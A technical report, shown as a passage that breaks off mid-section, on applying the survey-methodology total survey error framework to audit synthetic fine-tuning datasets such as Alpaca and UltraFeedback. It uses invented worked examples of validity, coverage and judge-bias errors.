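# Auditing synthetic instruction and preference datasets with a total-error framework

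## How fine-tuning data is built and what total survey error means

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues documents well but is bad at answering requests. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller collection of examples until it behaves like an assistant. An instruction dataset pairs prompts with example answers for the model to imitate. A preference dataset gives two or more answers to each prompt and labels which is better (the chosen answer) and which is worse (the rejected one).

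At first, people supplied most of the answers and labels used for fine-tuning. Because that is slow and expensive, models now produce many of them. In a synthetic dataset, a model called the generator writes the prompts or the answers. A model judge ranks answers in place of a human annotator.

People who train a model on a fine-tuning dataset treat it as representing something larger, such as the requests people will make or the judgements people would give. Pollsters do the same with the answers of a thousand respondents. Survey methodologists have spent some eighty years working out how a set of answers can differ from what it is meant to represent, and they call their framework total survey error. There is no agreed standard for using this framework to audit fine-tuning data.

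### An instruction dataset: Alpaca

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) presented a small assistant made at Stanford by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B model on 52,000 synthetic examples. The name now refers to both the model and the data. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which was meant to teach a model to follow instructions with almost no human writing.

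For Self-Instruct, Wang and labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example, and OpenAI's GPT-3 generated the rest. At each step, a script drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated by the model earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input followed by an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks, writing the input first skewed the data toward one label. On a task about spotting grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly produced correct sentences. For those tasks, it therefore produced the label first and then an input to fit. Filters removed malformed examples and any instruction too similar to one already in the pool, using a cut-off of 0.7 on ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap in word sequence between two texts from 0 to 1. The final dataset had 52,445 instructions and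 82,439 input-output examples.

One of the researchers then checked 200 examples by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the output was acceptable in only 58%, and every part of the example was acceptable in 54%. Wang and colleagues thought the faulty examples were still useful, since most had the right format or were partly correct. That is a fair defence if the aim is to teach a model what an answer looks like, but a weaker one if the model also learns the content.

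Taori and colleagues kept the 175 seeds and simplified the rest. According to tatsu-lab's *Stanford Alpaca*, the group's public code repository, they swapped GPT-3 for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions. They also dropped the special treatment of classification tasks, generated about twenty instructions per call, and kept one example for each. The generation script that tatsu-lab published shows the order of events:

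1. The script picks three seed tasks at random and puts them in a prompt. It draws only on the human-written seeds, never on earlier output, so every example in the file descends directly from three of the same 175 tasks.
2. The generator continues the list, writing instruction, input and output together.
3. The script discards instructions of three words or fewer, or of more than 150. It also discards those that open with "Write a program", a punctuation mark or a non-ASCII character, and those containing any of eighteen words and phrases such as "image", "map", "file" and "music".
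4. The script compares each survivor with every seed and every instruction kept so far, and drops it if the highest ROUGE-L score is above 0.7.
5. Whatever remains goes into the output file.

The word list is meant to remove requests that a text model cannot carry out, such as drawing a graph or opening a file. It would also remove some that the model can answer, such as a request to suggest music for a dinner party. The script has no step in which a person reads the answers. The whole dataset cost less than $500.

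Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses such a file to adjust a model's parameters so that, given a prompt, the example answer becomes more probable, word by word. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) write the objective as maximizing the log-likelihood of the answer given the instruction. The model is therefore trained to reproduce every answer in the file, good or bad. Wang and colleagues saw GPT-3's score rise from 6.8 to 39.9 after training on its own filtered output, on a benchmark of unseen tasks scored by ROUGE-L from 0 to 100. Models also pick up the style of the answers they are trained on. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were usually shorter than ChatGPT's, as text-davinci-003's were.

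### A preference dataset: UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected all 63,967 prompts in *UltraFeedback* from six public datasets, in very unequal portions. They included all of TruthfulQA and all of FalseQA's training set, which both test truthfulness. They took 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, and 10,000 each from the synthetic sets Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. The rest came from FLAN, a large collection of language-processing tasks, mostly at ten prompts per task. Cui and colleagues also searched for prompts that overlapped with three test sets they planned to use, and removed 48.

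Models wrote all the answers. For each prompt, a script picked four models at random from a pool of seventeen, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Pythia-12B. Each model also got a randomly chosen principle, a short instruction to be honest or helpful, for example, so that the answers would differ more. The researchers wrote one principle by hand for each quality they cared about, and GPT-4 wrote ten more on that pattern.

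GPT-4 also judged the answers. It received each prompt with all four answers at once and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, following a written description of each score and giving a reason for it. To train their own model, Cui and colleagues averaged each answer's four scores and treated the higher-scoring answer in a pair as chosen, which gave 340,025 pairs. GPT-4 was also one of the seventeen models that wrote answers, so for about 24% of prompts (4 in 17) it would have graded one of its own.

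To test how well such labels match human preferences, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, 100 from UltraFeedback and the rest from three test sets. GPT-4's labels matched a student's 59.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among win, tie and loss. The students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time, so GPT-4 matched a student about as often as another student did. That is a low standard, and the students' disagreement leaves the correct labels uncertain.

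Preference optimization uses these pairs, usually after SFT, to train a model to make chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method, first trains a separate reward model on the pairs to score any answer. The language model then generates answers and learns to produce higher-scoring ones, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, measuring each change against a frozen copy of the starting model. SimPO simplifies this further by dropping the frozen copy, and it corrects for answer length. Bhatia and colleagues describe all three as methods that learn from human-annotated preferences, but run them on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the labels. The algorithms work the same way with human or GPT-4 labels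 because the labels show only which answer was preferred.

### Total survey error in one poll

*Total Survey Error in Practice* (Biemer, de Leeuw et al., 2017) describes total survey error as the accumulation of all errors that may arise in designing, collecting, processing and analysing survey data. An error here is anything that moves the survey's estimate away from the true value, whether or not anyone made a mistake.

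*The total survey error framework*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, uses the example of a survey of attitudes to online privacy among adults living in France. Drawing conclusions about all these adults from the interviews takes two inferences, either of which can fail while the other is sound. The first, measurement, goes from what respondents say to what they think. The second, representation, goes from what respondents think to what all adults living in France think.

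Suppose the pollster wants to estimate the share of adults who worry about their online privacy, and the true share is 60%. The figures from here on are invented.

The target population is all adults in France. The pollster has no list of them, so it draws cases from a list of mobile numbers, called the frame. Coverage error arises because the list leaves out adults without a mobile phone and counts people with two phones twice. Leaving people out biases the estimate only if their answers differ, on average, from those of people on the list. If the missing adults are 10% of the population and 42% of them worry, compared with 62% of those on the list, the estimate is too high by 10% of the 20-point gap, or 2 points.

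The pollster dials 5,000 numbers chosen at random from the list. Sampling error comes from calling only part of the list. Only 1,000 people agree to talk. Nonresponse error comes from the people who were called but gave no usable answer. Like coverage error, it equals the share missing times the difference between those who answered and those who did not. It is serious in this poll because people who guard their privacy tend not to talk to strangers on the phone.

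On the measurement side, the pollster wants to know about worry but asks whether companies should do more to protect personal data. Plenty of people who never worry will say yes. This gap between what the pollster wants to measure and what the question measures is validity error, which many survey researchers call specification error. Measurement error is the difference between the recorded answer and the judgement it should record, as when respondents overstate their concern because an interviewer is listening. Processing error enters after the interviews, for instance if a clerk codes every "don't know" as a "no". This report also includes weighting under processing, although some survey researchers list it separately as adjustment error, on the representation side.

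| Stage | Average result after this stage | Change |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 60% | |
| Coverage | 62% | +2 |
| Sampling | 62% | 0 on average |
| Nonresponse | 57% | −5 |
| Validity | 63% | +6 |
| Measurement | 66% | +3 |
| Processing | 65% | −1 |

The poll overstates worry by 5 points. Most of the separate errors are small, and some cancel out. If the pollster spent the whole budget on eliminating nonresponse error only, the poll would be off by 10 points instead of 5. Biemer and colleagues also warn that reducing nonresponse may add measurement error, and that widening the sampling frame may increase nonresponse.

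### Bias, variance and sample size

The 5 points are bias. Bit by Bit explains the term by imagining the same survey run 1,000 times. The results would scatter, because each run reaches different people. Bias is the distance from the average of those results to the true value, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. Together they give the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the result and the truth:

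mean squared error = bias² + variance

For a percentage from a simple random sample, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share answering yes and n is the number of respondents. With p at 65% and n at 1,000, the variance is about 2.3 squared percentage points. Adding the squared bias of 25 gives a mean squared error of about 27.3. Its square root, 5.2 points, is a typical size for the whole error.

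If the pollster interviews 100,000 people instead of 1,000, the variance falls to about 0.02 and the typical error to 5.0 points, an improvement of only a fifth of a point. Chance differences between respondents cancel as their number grows, but every new respondent comes from the same list of mobile numbers and hears the same badly chosen question, so those errors repeat. Even the variance can shrink more slowly than the formula implies. If ten interviewers each influence answers in their own way, more interviews by the same ten will not average out those effects.

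A large sample can even mislead. With 1,000 respondents, the usual margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the pollster would report a range of about 62% to 68%, which does not include the true value. With 100,000, the range is far narrower and still excludes it. Biemer and colleagues call understated margins of error a major problem for the survey industry. But a method with a small bias and little scatter can land closer to the truth than an unbiased one that scatters widely, so eliminating bias isn't the only goal.

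Repeated runs like the imaginary 1,000 are possible with synthetic data, because anyone with access to the same generator could run Alpaca's script again. The new file would differ in which seeds the script drew and which words the generator produced, but it would still reflect the same pool of 175 seeds, the same list of banned words and the same generator tendencies. By analogy with the poll, the differences between runs are variance, and what the runs share is a source of bias. Going from 52,000 examples to 520,000 would not reduce that bias.

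### Where the scheme came from

The total survey error framework began to take shape in the 1940s. *Total survey error*, a 2010 review of its history by Robert Groves and Lars Lyberg, traces it to a practical worry that real surveys kept failing to meet the conditions under which sampling theory gives unbiased estimates. The framework has since become the central organizing structure of survey methodology.

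The framework has been less successful as a measuring tool. Groves and Lyberg concede that estimating the separate errors puts heavy demands on a survey's design, and that most surveys do not do it. They think its lasting value is in helping survey designers balance costs against errors. Groves and Little (2011), in *2011 Hansen Lecture*, add that the framework omits qualities that matter to the people who use the data. Smith (2011), in *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective*, argues that "error" should cover only differences between a true value and a measured one, and that anything broader needs another name. That definition is hard to apply to preference labels, since two reasonable people can rank the same pair of answers differently. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, nonetheless take the framework beyond surveys and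 relate it to the uncertainty of a model's predictions.

Researchers still train models on Alpaca and UltraFeedback, though both are old by the standards of the field. For experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, Bhatia and colleagues wanted two widely used instruction datasets of contrasting make-up, so they chose Alpaca as the synthetic one and WildChat as the natural one. WildChat's prompts come from real users, but its answers come from OpenAI's chat models, so a dataset can count as natural even when people wrote only the prompts. One group's choice is little evidence of how much synthetic data developers put into their own models.

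## Stating the target and mapping each error to a build step

Every error in the French poll was a deviation from a stated quantity, the share of adults in France who worry about their online privacy. A fine-tuning dataset has no errors in this sense until someone states what it should represent. The auditor's first task is to state this by deciding which prompts the dataset stands for, whose judgement counts, and which quality people are judging.

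Researchers often skip this step. Batzner and colleagues audited 63 studies of persona prompting, in which a model answers as if it were a described person, and found that they often left both the task and the target population vague, according to *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026). The target population is also unsettled for data labelling. In their short-course slides, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) state that a sample must represent its target population, then ask what that population is for labelling.

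### The running example

From here on, the example is an invented preference dataset of 60,000 pairs. One generator wrote all the answers, and one model judge labelled every pair. In 6,000 pairs, the prompt is a contested question, one where informed people disagree because they weigh values differently, such as whether to abolish inheritance tax. Each of these pairs has a balanced answer, which lays out the main positions and the reasons for them, and an answer that argues for one side.

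The auditor wants to know how often the balanced answer is the chosen one. It is chosen in 62% of the 6,000 pairs in the final file (3,720), whereas the target population would choose it in 50% (3,000). Chance cannot explain this 12-point gap, because if the pairs were independent random draws, the typical chance error would be √(0.62 × 0.38 / 6,000), or about 0.6 points. In a real audit, the auditor would not know the 50% figure and would have to estimate it by asking people, and that estimate would have its own errors.

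The 50% also means nothing until the auditor has made the three decisions. Suppose the auditor writes:

- **Prompts:** the contested questions that users will put to the assistant in its first year, counted as often as users ask them.
- **Judgement:** that of the adults who will use the assistant, each counting once.
- **Quality:** which answer would better help a person who has not yet made up their mind.

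Now the 50% is the result of a procedure that someone could in principle carry out. They would draw a question at random from those users will ask and a person at random from those who will use the assistant, show that person both answers, ask which would better help someone undecided, and repeat this many times.

Of the three, the choice of whose judgement should count is the hardest to defend. For niche tasks, Eckman and colleagues put expertise ahead of representativeness, so the target for a dataset about drug doses might be pharmacists' judgement. On contested questions, a majority's view can poorly represent everyone's. They give the example of a tweet attacking gay people, which a straight majority may rate as safe. A developer could also decide that its own written policy should settle such cases, which would make the target whatever the policy's writers would choose.

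*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) had three leading models answer on behalf of population groups and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. An auditor who used a model to fill in the 50% would probably make the largest errors about the people the dataset is already likely to miss.

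The 50% is also ambiguous. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, distinguish labelling tasks with one truth that all annotators share from tasks where each annotator has their own. The 50% could mean that everyone agrees which answer is better and the balanced one wins on half the questions, or that people split evenly on every question. A file with one label per pair can be right about every pair in the first case, but only about the overall proportion in the second, since no single label is correct for everybody. The target statement should therefore specify whether the dataset is meant to record a shared verdict or a spread of opinion.

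### Validity error

The French poll had a validity error because its question was about something other than worry. In a preference dataset, the instruction given to the annotator or model judge corresponds to the poll question. The error depends only on wording, so it can exist before anyone has produced a pair.

Suppose the developer of the invented file told the judge to pick "the more helpful and harmless answer". A user asks whether the country should abolish inheritance tax, and the judge compares a one-sided answer with a balanced one. "Helpful" could mean answering the question as put, which favours the one-sided answer, or giving the user the means to decide, which favours the balanced one. "Harmless" could mean free of dangerous information, in which case the answers tie, or unlikely to offend, which favours the balanced one. Only the second reading of "helpful" comes close to the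 target, which is about helping someone undecided.

To separate validity error from measurement error, imagine a flawless judge that applies the developer's instruction to every pair and never slips. Let q be the share of contested pairs in which it would choose the balanced answer. Setting all other errors aside,

62% − 50% = (q − 50%) + (62% − q)

The first bracket is validity error and the second is measurement error. A better judge shrinks only the second. If q were 70%, the real judge's mistakes would cancel part of the error caused by the wording, so a better judge would make the total error larger. Because this instruction is so vague, q also has a different value for each reading of "harmless."

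The size of a validity error depends on the target as well as the instruction, so the same labels can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's answers on four qualities, and balance on contested questions was not one of them. Someone who used UltraFeedback to teach balance would therefore start with a validity error, even though Cui and colleagues never set out to measure balance. Jacobs and Wallach argued more generally in 2021 that many failures of fairness and validity come from a mismatch between an idea such as "toxicity" or "merit" and the proxy that stands for it, and Chew and colleagues take up their argument.

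Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) describe in *TED-On* how survey researchers define the idea they want to measure, write or borrow questions for it, and then test the questions. Two of these tests carry over easily to dataset audits. Convergent validity requires that two measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity requires that a measure not simply track something else, such as the length of an answer. An auditor could have two similar groups of people label the same few hundred contested pairs, one group using the developer's wording and the other using the target's. The difference between the two shares estimates the validity error. A few hundred labels per group would usually be enough to detect a gap of 12 points, but not one of 2.

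### Earlier adaptations of total survey error

Several groups have adapted the survey framework to related kinds of data, and each adaptation covers a part of the pipeline that the others leave out.

The closest precedent is for human labelling. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, observe that annotating looks much like filling in a web survey, since both involve reading a prompt and choosing from a set of answers. Both also need accurate answers from a representative set of people. But survey respondents answer many different questions and finish when they run out, while annotators make similar judgements repeatedly and often stop when they like. Respondents also mostly answer questions about themselves, whereas annotators mostly judge something external. Preference labels fall between the two, because "which answer is more helpful?" is partly a question about the annotator's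 own opinion.

TED-On deals with traces of online behaviour, such as posts and likes. These traces are not answers to a researcher's question, so the researcher has no question to improve and must work out what each trace means. The framework fits prompts that developers collect from real conversations, like the 20,000 that UltraFeedback took from ShareGPT. Sen and colleagues treat the chosen platform as the frame and warn that traces are not independent reports from an equal number of people. One user can supply hundreds of prompts, and some accounts belong to organisations or automated programs. An audit must therefore count prompts and the people behind them separately.

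Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, try to follow the errors into a trained model, which neither of these adaptations does. Their Total Machine Learning Error model treats the training set as a sample, the labels as imperfect measurements, and the trained model's parameters as estimates. It assumes a true relation Y = f(X; Θ) + ε, where X is the input, Y the outcome and Θ the true parameters. Training yields Θ plus an error, which contributes to every prediction. On their account, most errors in the training data become bias when the model is applied to new cases. They concede Saidani and colleagues' criticism that survey errors are hard to translate into machine learning, and they do not try to quantify the separate errors. The assumption of one true relation is also harder to accept for preferences than for something like a business's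 industry code.

Sen, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) published total simulated survey error (TS2E), a framework for models that answer surveys in place of people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) summarises TS2E as attributing error to the stages of designing a simulation. In a case study on vote choice in the 2024 US election, the design decision with the strongest and most consistent effect on performance was whether the persona included attitudes such as party identification and ideology. This is a useful precedent for auditing a model judge because it ties an error to something the developer wrote and can change.

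The survey profession has begun applying the framework to its own use of AI. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), by a task force of AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, uses total survey error to assess the benefits and risks of AI in surveys and proposes a disclosure framework.

### The mapping

The table follows the order in which a developer builds a synthetic preference dataset. All the examples are invented.

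| Error | Counterpart in a synthetic pipeline | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The judge's instructions describe a different quality from the target | The judge treats "harmless" as "takes no side" | Have people label the same pairs under both wordings |
| Coverage | The seed prompts leave out or repeat target prompts, or the annotator pool leaves out people whose judgement counts | No seed prompt concerns land reform | Compare topics with a log of real requests, and annotators with the target population |
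| Sampling | The script draws only some prompts, and one of many possible answers to each | A second run gives 61% | Run the pipeline several times and compare the results |
| Nonresponse | The generator refuses, or the judge returns no usable label | The generator will not argue one side on abortion, so the pair never forms | Log every attempt, and compare failures with successes |
| Measurement | The judge's label differs from the judgement it should record | The judge favours whichever answer comes first | Swap the order of the answers, and compare the labels with careful human ones |
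| Processing | Filters, conversions, merging or weighting change the data | A length filter removes mostly one-sided answers | Recalculate the share after every step |

Eckman and colleagues have published part of this mapping in slides. They match validity to whether a label reflects the concept, and measurement error to the effects of individual annotators. They match coverage and sampling to which annotators and cases are missing or selected. The slides have no rows for nonresponse or processing, so those counterparts are inferences from the survey definitions. The mapping is for human labelling, so extending it to a model judge is a further inference.

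The generator has a different role in each kind of dataset. In an instruction dataset, the prompt is the question, the generator is the respondent, and the developer records its answer. A generator that always gives the same side of an argument causes measurement error. In a preference dataset, the judge is the respondent, and the two answers are part of the question. The same one-sidedness in the generator causes coverage error, because some answers are never compared.

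Different faults can also produce the same gap in the final file. The file may have no prompts about land reform because no seed mentioned the subject, or because a filter deleted every prompt containing the word "land". The auditor should assign the gap to the step that caused it and count it once. New seeds would fix the gap only in the first case.

### Where the analogy strains

A pollster's population has a fixed size, but a generator can keep producing text indefinitely. Puts and colleagues explain the difference with an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming, in which a machine makes bolts and its owner packs them in boxes of 100. The owner may ask how many bolts in one box are defective, which is a fixed number that can be found by inspecting every bolt. The owner may also ask how many defective bolts the machine makes on average. This average includes bolts that do not exist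 yet, so estimating it requires an assumption about how the machine behaves, however many bolts the owner inspects.

The 62% is exact for the 6,000 contested pairs in the finished dataset, with no sampling error. A developer who will train once on this file needs to know about its contents, but one who plans to order another batch also needs to know about the generator and judge that produced it.

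Some survey mathematics works only for the box. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proved that the gap between a dataset's average and the population's is the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the dataset includes that person, N is the size of the population, n is the size of the dataset, and σ is the spread of the answers. Using the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a US election survey, Meng estimated that ρ was only −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump in 2016. Suppose 1% of eligible US voters, about 2.3 million people, answered with the same ρ. The formula's square-root term would be about 10 and σ about 0.5, so the error would be roughly 2.5 percentage points, as large as the typical error of a random sample of 400. An auditor could use the formula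 for prompts that a developer picked from a log of known size, but not for a generator's output, because N has no value there.

Running a generator again is also unlike interviewing another person. Suchecki and Florès built synthetic respondents from the profiles of 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer repeatedly for the same profiles. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that their profiles could not explain. More runs give a more precise estimate of what the model tends to produce, but according to *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), they don't change the difference between that tendency and the target.

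The data also serves a different purpose. A poll estimates a proportion, while Eckman and colleagues point out that labelled data is meant to teach a model patterns it can apply to unseen cases. So errors that cancel in a proportion may not cancel in training. The 12-point gap in the invented file is a net 720 pairs. It could come from 720 labels that wrongly favour the balanced answer, or from 1,720 of those and 1,000 that wrongly favour the one-sided answer. The 62% is the same either way, but in the second case the model trains on 2,720 wrong labels. If the two kinds of error cluster in different topics, the model may learn, for example, to be too cautious about taxation and too partisan about immigration.

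Even random labeling errors can distort a dataset. Suppose the target population prefers the balanced answer 90% of the time on moral questions and 10% of the time on economic ones, with equal numbers of each. If the judge flips one label in ten at random, the shares become 82% and 18%. The file now understates the difference between the two kinds of question, but the overall share is still 50%, so an auditor who checks only that figure would find nothing wrong. Chew and colleagues credit Gruber and colleagues with the general result that training on error-prone labels produces systematic bias even when the errors are unsystematic.

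The two fields also disagree about what "representative" means. Eckman and colleagues contrast surveys, which sample rare groups in proportion to their numbers, with machine learning, which oversamples them so that the model has enough examples to learn from. Contested questions make up 10% of the invented file. If they made up 2% of real requests, a survey researcher would weight them down because their share is five times too large, while a developer might consider the larger share good design. The auditor should count the difference as an error only if the target statement gives a proportion for the whole file. The audited quantity here concerns only contested questions, so their share of the file does not affect it.

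The most serious strain comes from using one generator and one judge. Survey formulas for sampling error assume that mistakes by different respondents are at least partly independent. Chew and colleagues write the label that annotator i gives to case j on occasion t as

label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j is the true label, β_j is error due to the difficulty of the case, ρ_i is the annotator's lasting tendency (unrelated to Meng's ρ), and σ_ijt is momentary noise. They developed this for people, but it shows what happens with a model judge. Average the labels over 6,000 pairs and the momentary noise nearly vanishes. The judge's tendency stays at full size, because the same ρ_i is in every label. Suppose such tendencies typically amount to 6 points. Nine judges with independent tendencies, dividing the work equally, would bring the typical error down to 6/√9, or 2 points. With a single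 judge it is 6 points whether the file has 6,000 pairs or 6 million. A lasting habit of the generator works in the same way, and it may pass to the trained model as an inherited trait.

Adding judges helps less if the models share their mistakes. *Wrong Together* (2026) compared six models that simulated survey respondents on 60 questions in 12 countries, and tested whether disagreement among the models could flag invalid results. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, disagreement scored 0.71 for the answers of a single group and 0.87 for differences between groups. The second score was higher because part of the models' error was shared by all of them and was the same for every group in a country. Disagreement cannot detect that part, but subtracting one group's answers from another's removes it. Even after the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement were set aside for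 human checking, 54.8% of the rest were invalid.

An auditor can therefore trust a difference between two topics in the same file somewhat more than a single level, such as the 62%. If every available judge leans toward balanced answers, their agreement will make the 62% look sound, and only labels from people in the target population can reveal the 12-point error.

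## Checking which prompts, people and values are missing

Coverage error arises before a script draws any prompts, because the script can only draw on what the developer gave it. A preference dataset has three frames that can be incomplete: the prompts, the people whose judgement the labels represent, and the candidate answers offered for comparison. Each needs its own check, because a dataset could cover every topic users ask about and take its labels from a representative panel, yet omit an answer that many panel members would have preferred.

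Researchers who generate synthetic text often mention diversity without tying it to specific people. Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data*, reviewed 52 papers and found that 25 used the word "diverse" or "diversity". Only one started from the needs of its end users, shoppers with limited English whose misspelled searches failed.

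### The size of a coverage error

Suppose the seeds for the invented file leave out topics that account for 20% of the contested questions users ask. The target population would choose the balanced answer in 52% of pairs on the covered topics, but in only 42% on the missing ones. The bias is the same calculation as for the adults without mobile phones in the French poll:

coverage bias = share missing × (mean of covered − mean of missing)

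= 0.20 × (52% − 42%) = +2 points

The true figure is the weighted average of the two groups, 0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 42% = 50%. A file with only the covered topics would show 52% even if every later step were perfect, so coverage accounts for 2 of the 12 points by which the actual file overstates the balanced answer.

As in the poll, missing topics bias the average only if people judge them differently from the topics included. Even without biasing the average, missing topics could do harm, because the model would train on no examples about them.

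### Comparing prompts with a log of real use

To find the missing share, the auditor needs a record of what people ask. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, built one by offering two free online chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to anyone who agreed to the publication of their conversations. By May 2024 they had about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses. A later release runs to July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) selected the 37,845 conversations in that release whose metadata placed the user in Australia and sorted them by topic. An auditor whose assistant will serve one country should filter the log in the same way.

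Language is the easiest property to compare. English makes up 53% of the turns in WildChat, Chinese 13% and Russian 12%. Alpaca is entirely in English, and ShareGPT, which supplied almost a third of UltraFeedback's prompts, is 92% English. Some kinds of request are also nearly absent from synthetic data. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat as toxic, mostly for sexual content, but only 0.01% of Alpaca's prompts. That difference is an error only if the target statement includes such requests.

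Checking topics takes more work, but Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe a usable method in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between people from many countries and 21 language models. To find out who talks about what, the researchers used a model to convert each opening prompt into 768 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar numbers. They compressed these to 20 numbers per prompt and ran an algorithm that clusters nearby prompts, which produced 22 topics. For each topic, they then divided the share of prompts from a given group of people by the share expected from that group's size.

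The same ratio works for coverage, although this use is an inference. The auditor pools the log with the file, clusters them so that both have the same topics, and divides each topic's share of the file by its share of the log. A ratio of zero means the topic is missing from the file. In PRISM, 30% of prompts fitted no cluster. An auditor should read a sample of such prompts instead of discarding them, since rare subjects are likely to be among them. The log sample must also be large. Zhao and colleagues classified 1,000 conversations by type of task, and a contested topic that makes up 0.2% of requests would appear about twice in a sample of that size.

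For the contested questions in the invented file, the comparison might look like this:

| Topic | Share of log | Share of file | File ÷ log | People choosing the balanced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | 30% | 37.5% | 1.25 | 55% |
| Immigration | 20% | 25% | 1.25 | 49% |
| Other covered topics | 30% | 37.5% | 1.25 | 51% |
| Religion in schools | 12% | 0% | 0 | 40% |
| Land reform | 8% | 0% | 0 | 45% |

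The covered topics all have a ratio of 1.25 only because they fill the space the missing ones left. If some topics are also over-counted relative to others, the short formula is not enough, and the auditor should add up every row:

coverage bias = sum over topics of (share of file − share of log) × mean for the topic

For the table, this again gives a bias of +2 points. If taxation made up half the file and the other two covered rows a quarter each, the bias would be +2.5 points.

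The last column is the most expensive to fill in because it requires human labels. The auditor takes prompts on the missing topics from the log, has the same generator write pairs of answers, and asks members of the target population to choose between them. With 400 independent labels on the missing topics and 400 on the covered ones, the 10-point difference would have a typical error of about 3.5 points. Multiplying by the 20% share gives an error of 0.7 points in the estimated bias, which is precise enough to be useful. Without labels on the missing topics, the auditor could say only that the bias lies between −9.6 and +10.4 points.

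Zhao and colleagues also compared datasets without using topics. They trained a copy of Llama-2 7B, a small Meta model, on the user prompts in each of several datasets and measured the probability each copy assigned to the prompts in the others. If one dataset covers another, the copy trained on the first should assign high probability to the prompts in the second. The copy trained on WildChat predicted the prompts in ShareGPT and Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset, better than any other copy except the one trained on the dataset being predicted. The test is quick, but it gives only one score per pair of datasets, and a difference in spelling or prompt length could worsen that score as easily as a missing subject could.

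### Why contested topics go missing

Model-written prompts are most likely to omit the topics this audit is about. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants for new conversations with four models. They also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile and the same instructions, which included a request to discuss something controversial. The simulated users favoured long-running policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only the real people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK, and they also brought up events that happened after GPT-4o's training data ended.

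Kirk, Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's training and safety constraints. They tested one fairly old model with simple role-play instructions, so a newer generator may do better. Their result is still a good reason to check first for politically sensitive and recent subjects when comparing a synthetic file with a log.

### The benchmark has coverage errors too

The users of a single free chatbot don't represent everyone. Zhao and colleagues hosted theirs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, and suspect that most users were connected to the IT world. Links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums, and the anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss topics they would avoid elsewhere. A few users can also account for much of the log. One prompt designed to make the chatbot write explicit stories appears 3,903 times but came from only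 211 users, who sent it about 18 times each on average.

The benchmark depends on which chat log is used. According to *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, WildChat has a distinct cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M, another log of about a million conversations, has one about chemistry. Chinese makes up 13% of turns in WildChat and 2.5% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Results from a single log can also vary with how researchers select and count the data. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) includes language counts for about 181,000 WildChat conversations, of which under 4% are in Chinese. The counts also list 1,239 conversations in Latin, more than in Korean and Indonesian combined, presumably because of errors in automatic language detection.

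The target in the running example is what users will ask in the assistant's first year. No log of that exists yet, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison with a second log and report both results. If the missing share were 12% in the second log instead of 20%, with the same 10-point difference, the bias would be 1.2 points. Once the assistant is running, the developer's own logs would be a better benchmark, though they also omit people the product has already discouraged from using it.

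### Whose judgement the labels represent

Early preference datasets relied on very few people. According to project disclosures compiled by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 28 people in the United States contributed more than 80% of the feedback in HH-RLHF, the dataset of human judgements that Anthropic released in 2022.

PRISM was a deliberate attempt to do better. The researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They matched samples in the US and the UK to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and ran separate recruitment in 31 other countries so that no region would dominate. The participants were born in 75 countries, which sounds close to global coverage. The full breakdown shows how uneven it is:

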